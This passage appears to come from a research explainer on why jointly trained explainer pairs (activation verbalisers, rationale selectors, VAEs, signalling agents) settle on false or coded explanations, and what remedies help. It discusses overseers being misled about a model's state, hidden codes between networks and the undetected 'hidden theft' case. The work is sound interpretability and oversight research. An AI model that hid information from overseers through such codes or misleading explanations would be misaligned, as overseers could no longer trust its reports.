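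People who oversee a model need to play a "discriminative" game, in which they read the same message but have to pick a true account of the model's state from several false ones. The verbaliser has never trained with these overseers and doesn't know which false accounts they will consider. An explanation that the vault's predictor is processing "a robbery with a diamond" might be enough to find the right activation among thousands, but it wouldn't tell the overseers whether the robbery succeeded.

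The earlier proof that a reversible change of wording leaves reconstruction unaffected has a counterpart for human readers. Let *J*<sub>*M*</sub> be how well a reader *M* separates true accounts from false ones, and let *σ* be the change of wording. Denamganaï proves that

*J*<sub>*M*</sub>(*σ* ∘ verbaliser) = *J*<sub>*M* ∘ *σ*</sub>(verbaliser).

On the left, the verbaliser uses words in a new sense, but the reader interprets them in the old one. On the right, the verbaliser uses words as before, but the reader assigns them the wrong meanings. Both cases produce the same mistakes, and the reconstruction score detects neither case.

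Denamganaï points out that the false-start pair isn't an exact rewording of the normal one. Still, the two trained pairs have almost the same reconstruction score, even though their claims are very different.

Denamganaï also conjectures that the failure to rule out similar falsehoods comes from the reconstruction objective itself, not from the particular models tested. A simplified form of the argument concerns a reader that compares texts by the activations the reconstructor builds from them. If the reconstructor's output changes at most in proportion to the share of words that change, and the scores have normally distributed noise, then

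chance of ranking the true account first ≤ ½ + *Kw*/√(2π).

Here *w* is the share of words in which the two accounts differ, and *K* measures how strongly the reconstructor responds to changed words compared with the noise. When *K* is 2, the limit is 0.90 if the accounts differ in half their words, but only 0.54, barely better than a guess, if they differ in one word out of twenty. Two accounts can contradict each other while differing in only one word, as "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is gone" do.

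The same reasoning may explain why training repaired so little in the false-start run. If correcting a claim barely changes the rebuilt activation, it barely changes the reward, and random variation in the rest of the verbaliser's wording can easily hide the difference. The general conjecture remains unproved, though, and a reconstructor could learn to respond strongly to a few important words.

Joint training may not be the only cause of the problem. Denamganaï tried an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations without a reconstructor. A language model that read the oracle's descriptions of Gemma-3-12B's activations closed 19% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score, compared with 26% for the autoencoder's explanations. The oracle was given only one general request and read a layer it had not been trained on, so it may do better with specific questions.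 But training without a reconstructor was not enough by itself to produce descriptions that ruled out false accounts.

### Adding a reward for truth

When Dingeto rewarded the verbaliser for grounded claims, it merged and rearranged its sentences in ways that raised the reward, but a separate check found no increase in grounded claims. Choosing the best of five explanations with the help of a truth judge reduced the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%, because there were too few truthful explanations to choose from.

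Dingeto also trained the model under study to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. This removed information that probes could previously read. An activation can become easier to reconstruct by losing whatever the verbaliser does not describe.

The remedy that worked, called RECAP, trains the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read. During training, simple linear predictors try to read these facts from its activations, and their errors add to the model's usual loss:

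*L* = *L*<sub>language</sub> + *w* · *L*<sub>facts</sub>.

In the synthetic stories, new autoencoders trained on such models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. With RECAP, 44% of the words the verbaliser claimed were in the text were actually there, compared with 6% without it. Some false wording still affected the reconstruction.

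A new linear probe was more reliable than the verbaliser. It gave a true claim a higher score than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto therefore recommends checking explanations against a probe. In another test, an attacker replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The probe still separated true from false claims 95% of the time, but did no better than chance on the model without RECAP.

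The predictors have to remain in use. Most of their benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without them, but applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it. The benefit was also limited to the chosen facts. For words that RECAP did not cover, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model.

In the vault example, developers could use RECAP for the door's position or for crude tampering, because they have correct labels for both. They have no correct labels for tampering that leaves no trace on camera, so the predictors could still learn to detect only what a viewer would notice.

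Denamganaï proposes adding the discriminative game to the autoencoder's training, so that the pair is also rewarded when its explanations support a true account over a similar false one. This also requires known truths, but researchers might create some by directly altering a model's internal state without changing the conversation. They would then know something about the state that nobody could infer from the text, which is closer to the case of the fooled camera. However, the altered states might be unlike any that occur naturally, and the researchers would have to confirm by other means that the change had the intended effect.

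How long such a reward would have to last depends on why the false-start pair stayed false. If the pair was stuck at a local minimum, a temporary reward could move it out, as temporarily raising *w* did for the inverted encoder. If true and false explanations are nearly equally good solutions, the pair could drift back once the reward ended. The normal run started with true descriptions and lost most of its plausible claims, which suggests the reward might have to be permanent.

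## Where else do jointly trained pairs get stuck, and what gets them out?

Zhang and Turner's experiment is recent and small, but researchers have studied jointly trained pairs for years in other settings. These include text classifiers that show which words they used, generative models that compress data into a code, and signalling games in which a sender and a receiver invent a language. In all of these settings, the pair can settle on a poor solution when a better one exists.

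### A classifier that adapts to a bad selector

In 2016, Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a text classification model that shows the evidence for its predictions. A selector picks a small part of the text, and a classifier predicts the label from that part alone. In a beer review, the selector might pick "stale cereal grains dominate", and the classifier would predict a bad rating for aroma. The training data doesn't mark which words to pick. Both parts train on the error in the final label, usually with penalties that keep the selection short and unbroken.

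The classifier receives just the text that the selector picks, so it can learn to predict well only from a poor selection. A better selection would then increase the error, so training does not push the selector toward one. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) calls this interlocking, and it is the closest known match to Turner's loop. The paper illustrates it with invented losses for a text of two sentences, one more useful than the other.

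| | Classifier tuned to the useful sentence | Classifier tuned to the weak sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the useful sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks the weak sentence | 20 | 2 |

A pair that has settled on the weak sentence has a loss of 2. If only the selector changes, the loss rises to 10, and if only the classifier changes, it rises to 20.

Changing the selector and classifier together gradually doesn't help either. Let *p* be the probability that the selector picks the useful sentence. The classifier tuned to that sentence has an average loss of 20 − 19*p*, and the other classifier has 2 + 8*p*. Even if the better of the two is always in use, the loss climbs from 2 at *p* = 0 to 7.3 at *p* = 2/3 before it falls to 1 at *p* = 1. Yu and colleagues proved that the loss with the best classifier is always concave in the selector's probabilities, so it can rise and then fall,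 as it does here, but it can't fall and then rise. A concave loss can also be a straight line. A classifier that handled both sentences well would have a loss of 2 − *p*, which falls steadily as *p* increases. The trap therefore depends on the classifier doing badly on sentences it wasn't trained on.

The researchers used beer reviews, whose first sentence is usually about appearance, to produce interlocking on purpose. They pretrained the classifier on only the first sentences, then trained the pair to rate aroma or palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). They used F1, on which 100 is perfect, to measure how much the selections overlapped with words that people had highlighted.

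| Pretraining on first sentences | Aroma F1 | Aroma accuracy | Palate F1 | Palate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 84.2% | 51.0 | 83.8% |
| 10 epochs | 61.5 | 82.6% | 5.5 | 77.3% |
| 15 epochs | 49.3 | 80.4% | 1.3 | 77.1% |
| 20 epochs | 11.0 | 76.8% | 0.6 | 75.6% |

After 20 epochs, the selector picked the first sentence of every test review for the palate rating, although that sentence contained the relevant words in only 0.2% of reviews. Accuracy fell by just eight points. Ordinary training finds a better solution, but the pair didn't reach one from this starting point.

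An easy clue can have the same effect without any pretraining. Yu and colleagues put a comma or a full stop in front of each review, chosen to match the label 80% of the time. Although the real evidence predicts the label better than that, on the aroma task the selector picked the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews, and F1 fell to 3.4.

### Remedies for interlocking

Yu and colleagues' remedy adds a second classifier, which sees the whole text with each part weighted by the selector's preferences. The selector learns from this classifier, and a penalty keeps the two classifiers' answers close together. F1 rose from 11.0 to 46.3 in the hardest aroma test but stayed at 0.6 in the hardest palate test. Training with the weighted text alone also failed on that palate test, so the researchers suspect another cause, that the overtrained classifier no longer passed back useful gradients. *Interlock-Free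 Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) adds that the method can't guarantee an escape from the bad equilibrium and has an extra setting to tune.

*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) has the selector and the classifier share one text encoder. The selector reads the full text, so the classifier benefits from what the encoder has learned about words outside the selection. This method reached an F1 of 52.9 in the hardest palate test.

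A simpler remedy did better still, with an F1 of 61.0 in the same test. *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the classifier learn more slowly than the selector. If the selector shows 13% of the text, the classifier learns at 13% of the selector's rate. The comparison with the 2021 results is only rough, because those models selected whole sentences and the later ones selected words.

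Meaningless snippets from good and bad reviews look much alike, so a classifier can tell them apart only if its answer changes very sharply between similar inputs. Snippets with real opinions differ more. A classifier that learns slowly doesn't develop such sharp distinctions early in training, so at that stage the pair can reduce its error only if the selector finds better evidence.

The benefit was largest with a pretrained language model. When both parts used BERT, the standard method's F1 for appearance was 14.7, compared with 72.3 for a much smaller network. Sharing an encoder raised the BERT score to 29.8, and slowing the classifier raised it to 85.0. The cause of the poor BERT results is unclear, but they count against the hope, from the theory of wide networks, that larger models will avoid getting stuck. This matters for Turner's scheme because its reporter would probably start as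 a pretrained language model.

In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) freeze each candidate selector and train a new classifier for it from scratch, so the classifier isn't adapted to an earlier selector. They score the result, and a genetic algorithm then combines and mutates the best selectors. In the two-sentence example, this method compares a loss of 2 with a loss of 1 directly, without passing through the higher losses between them.

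On a dataset of hateful posts, the method reached an F1 of 42.6, while the best competitor reached 36.2. Its classification score was lower, at 69.7 compared with 73.9. When the researchers put one badly trained selector into the starting population, F1 still reached 42.8 after 150 rounds. The shared encoder reached only 7.2 from a similarly bad start, so its success on beer reviews didn't extend to this dataset. Each run of the method took about 78 minutes instead of 4, with small networks and texts of at most 30 tokens. Ruggeri and Signorelli also changed how they scored candidates, so the fresh classifiers may not explain all of the improvement.

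They criticise a method that uses less compute, which trains the selector and classifier together, discards the selector, and then trains a new one for the frozen classifier. Their objection is that the classifier may already have interlocked with the first selector during joint training. The same objection applies to replacing only the encoder in Turner's scheme after the reporter has adapted to a bad encoder.

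### When the selection becomes a code

The selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the rating and signal it to the classifier through the words it selects. Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this by pretraining the selector to pick the first word of positive reviews and skip it in negative ones, so that the classifier could ignore what the words meant. In the most extreme case, the standard pair predicted the palate rating correctly 87.6% of the time, but its word selection had an F1 of only 8.8.

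Slowing the classifier raised F1 to 59.7 in this case, but accuracy was 81.8%. The shared encoder had an F1 of 51.0 and an accuracy of 84.8%. The pair with the code was the most accurate of the three, so better evidence didn't require a lower error. Liu and colleagues (2023) say that cooperative games like this converge easily, and that the difficulty is which equilibrium they converge to.

A code can also start by accident. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each text, with no reward for helping the classifier. The classifier still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full texts got only about 58% from the same snippets, so they contained little opinion. The high training accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, but it would have rewarded the selector for meaningless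 choices during training.

Their remedy adds an attacker network that looks for snippets that make the classifier give the wrong label, and trains the classifier to answer "50–50" on those snippets. The attacker can find a full stop in almost any review, so a classifier that relies on full stops is easy to fool. Strong praise is harder to find in a bad review. In Turner's scheme, an attacker might look for irrelevant beliefs that change the reporter's answer, such as a belief about the door that changes the answer about the diamond.

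These experiments only partly resemble Turner's scheme. A selector can leave out or misuse evidence, but it can't write a false sentence. The classifier can't recover the full text, whereas a simulating reporter may recover the footage from the encoder's output. The labels in these experiments are also correct for every kind of review, so they have no equivalent of the fooled camera, where a bad pair's mistakes never enter the loss.

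### Encoders and decoders that stop using the code

A variational autoencoder compresses data into a short code and generates new data from codes. Its encoder gives each input *x* a probability distribution over codes *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild the input from a code drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

average log *p*(*x* | *z*) − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*), *p*(*z*)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the input. The second penalizes the difference between the encoder's distribution *q* and a fixed distribution *p*(*z*). Because *p*(*z*) is the same for every input, the encoder can avoid the penalty entirely only by ignoring its input.

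In posterior collapse, the encoder does that and the decoder ignores the code. This happens most often with powerful decoders, such as text models that predict each word from the words before it and can work without a code. Changing either part alone doesn't help, because the code contains no information for the decoder to use, and a more informative code would incur the penalty while the decoder still ignored it. Turner's predictor could likewise ignore the imitator.

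One account blames the training dynamics. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, start from another way of writing the same objective:

log *p*(*x*) − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*), *p*(*z* | *x*)).

Here *p*(*z* | *x*) is the distribution of codes that the decoder implies for an input. Early in training, the decoder starts to associate different codes with different inputs, which improves the first term. But the encoder still gives every input nearly the same codes, so the mismatch in the second term grows. Training can reduce the mismatch by improving the encoder or by making the decoder ignore the code.

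He et al. observed this with 500 synthetic sequences, each encoded as a single number. The codes implied by the decoder spread out at first, while the encoder's codes stayed near zero. The decoder's codes then drifted back to zero too.

Their remedy keeps the same objective but updates the encoder until it stops improving before each decoder update, which takes roughly 30 to 100 encoder updates. Normal training resumes once the code's information about the input stops increasing, usually within five epochs. The results below are for two collections of texts. "Error" is the negative log-likelihood on new texts, and "information" is the mutual information between text and code.

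| Training | Yahoo error | Yahoo information | Yelp error | Yelp information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a code | 328.0 | – | 358.1 | – |
| Standard | 329.0 | 0.0 | 358.3 | 0.0 |
| KL weight raised gradually to 1 | 328.6 | 0.0 | 357.9 | 0.0 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.2 | 332.2 | 3.3 | 360.7 | 3.0 |
| Extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 3.0 | 356.9 | 2.4 |
| Extra updates and gradual KL weight | 326.7 | 2.9 | 355.9 | 2.4 |

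Extra encoder updates prevented the collapse and reduced the error, so the collapsed pair wasn't the best solution to the original objective. But the improvement was small, and on Yahoo a language model with no code was slightly better than the model with extra updates alone. A low KL weight also made the pair use its code, but it worsened the fit.

The extra updates made training 2.2 to 3.7 times as long. Using fewer of them worked less well. On Yelp, the information was 1.0 with ten encoder updates per decoder update, compared with 2.8 with fifty. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) accepts the explanation but considers the remedy too slow, and instead normalises the encoder's outputs, which takes almost no extra time.

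A rival account attributes collapse to the objective. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, study models that treat each input as a reconstruction plus random noise of fixed variance. They derive a threshold for the assumed noise variance, equal to the variance of the data in its most variable direction, above which collapse becomes the stable outcome.

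For example, suppose each data point is a single number, the data have a variance of 1, and the decoder is linear. If the assumed noise has a variance of 0.5, the best decoder uses the code to supply the other 0.5. If the noise has a variance of 1.5, it already exceeds the variation in the data, so using the code worsens both the fit and the model's score. No training schedule can fix that. The developer has to assume less noise, which changes the objective. In a test with synthetic data whose largest variance was 1, the KL term fell to zero once the assumed noise reached 1.

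The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different models. The text models of He and colleagues have no noise variance to set, and a new training schedule found better solutions to the same objective. Li and colleagues describe models for which no better solution to the objective exists. *λ-VAE* (2026) criticises remedies that change the whole objective. It argues that the dimensions of the code polarise as collapse begins and that this polarisation causes further collapse, so it corrects each dimension separately.

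Posterior collapse is a weaker analogy for Turner's worry than interlocking, because a human-simulating encoder still passes on plenty of information about the footage, whereas a collapsed encoder passes on none. Researchers studying collapse count any informative code as a success because nobody has to read the code. Extra encoder updates might get a predictor to use the human-simulating encoder's output, but they wouldn't ensure that the simulated person's beliefs are true.

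### Signalling games

In a signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both get a reward if the act fits the state. The signals have no meaning at first. With two states and two signals, there are two perfect codes, one the reverse of the other, as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains. Both codes yield the same reward, so the game favours neither.

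With three equally likely states, the pair can also settle on a code that works only some of the time. Suppose the states are "safe", "hidden theft" (the camera still shows the diamond) and "open theft", and the signals are A, B and C.

| State | Signal | Receiver's guess | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | A | "Safe" or "hidden theft", half the time each | 1/2 |
| Hidden theft | A | "Safe" or "hidden theft", half the time each | 1/2 |
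| Open theft | B or C, half the time each | "Open theft" | 1 |

The average success is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 2/3. Game theorists call this arrangement partial pooling, because two states share a signal. The sender can't improve the average alone, since the receiver guesses "open theft" after both B and C. The receiver can't either, since the two states that share A are equally likely.

To escape, the pair has to free signal C for hidden theft. Let the sender use C for hidden theft with a small probability *ε*, and let the receiver interpret C as hidden theft with the same probability. Let *x* be how often the sender uses B for open theft, and *y* how often the receiver takes A to mean "safe". The average success is then

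[2 − *ε*(1 − *x*) − *ε*(1 − *y*) + *ε*²]/3.

When *x* and *y* are both 1/2, this is below 2/3 for every *ε* between 0 and 1, so small joint changes make things worse. When both are 0.9, the change helps once *ε* exceeds 0.2. When both are 1, C is unused and the receiver never guesses hidden theft, so any small joint change helps.

Before the escape begins, changing *x* and *y* has no effect on success. The equilibrium is a flat stretch with exits at the ends. Without noise, learning does not push the pair along it, but random variation can carry the pair to an exit. How easily this happens depends on the learning rule.

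A common learning rule uses urns. The sender has an urn for each state, with a ball for each signal. It draws a ball to choose the signal and adds another ball of the same kind after a success. The receiver chooses its act the same way, from an urn for each signal. If a sender's urn starts with one ball for each of three signals, each signal has a probability of 1/3. After 97 successes with signal A, A has a probability of 98% and each alternative 1%. One more success with an alternative would then hardly change these probabilities, so accidents early in learning can have lasting effects.

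In large, randomly mixing populations with two states, evolutionary models always reach one of the two perfect codes, according to *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022). When agents could choose their partners, they also formed stable groups with hybrid codes. An agent with a hybrid code sends in one perfect code and reads in the other, so it communicates perfectly with a partner that does the reverse but fails with agents that share its hybrid code. The fact that a pair communicates well therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone else would understand its signals.

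Random changes can also prevent a population from getting stuck for good. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (2013) shows that any player's improvement increases a single measure of success, which is similar to a shared training loss. It then studies agents that imitate one another under persistent random changes. These agents need not settle in any one state, and the same randomness can also disturb a good code.

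More states create more chances for pooling. Three states have 3 pairs that could share a signal, four have 6, and ten have 45. If the sender's code assigns a random signal to each state, the chance that every state gets its own signal is 22% for three states, 9% for four and 0.04% for ten. Learning repairs many bad starting codes, so these figures don't give the failure rates. The failures also become harder to notice with more states, because a code that pools one pair succeeds 67% of the time with three states and 90% with ten.

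The important difference from Turner's scheme is that the game includes hidden thefts and rewards correct guesses about them, so a pair that pools hidden thefts with "safe" loses a third of its reward. Turner's training set has no labelled hidden thefts, so the same pooled code would succeed every time there.

### A new schedule or a new objective?

As in the toy models, changing the training schedule can be enough when a better pair has a lower loss, but the objective has to change when a bad pair's loss is as low as the good pair's.

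| Problem | Is there a solution with a better training score? | What worked or could work |
|---|---|---|
| Selector stuck on the first sentence | Yes | A slower classifier, or a fresh one for each selector |
| Selector signals the rating with the first word | Not clearly | A slower classifier; an attacker that penalises codes might help |
| Text model ignores its code | Yes, slightly | Extra encoder updates |
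| Autoencoder assumes too much noise | No | Assuming less noise |
| Partial pooling with every state rewarded | Yes | Random variation |
| Partial pooling with one state never rewarded | No | Rewarding the missing state |

The schedules that worked for selectors and autoencoders both made the encoder-like part learn faster than the part reading it. The direct equivalent in Turner's scheme would be to slow the reporter or update the encoder several times for each reporter update. Slowing the reporter also works in the toy model of the inverted encoder. With *w* = 0.05, a start at *e* = −0.3 and *r* = 0.1 led to the inverted pair, but the same start leads to the good pair if the reporter learns at a tenth of the encoder's rate, because the reporter still reads in the right direction by the time the encoder is no longer inverted.

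The selector that signalled ratings with the first word is a partial exception to the division between schedules and objectives. With a slower classifier, the selector chose much better evidence, though accuracy was lower, so a schedule can influence which of several solutions training finds. But if the objective doesn't favour the honest solution, longer training or a faster classifier could bring back the first-word code.

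A slower reporter would take little compute to try in Turner's scheme, far less than training a new reporter for every version of the encoder. In the beer experiments, the slower classifier didn't delay convergence. Slowing the reporter could reduce the risk that it adapts to an encoder's early mistakes about things people can check, but it wouldn't help with an encoder that correctly reports open thefts and describes every hidden theft as "safe".
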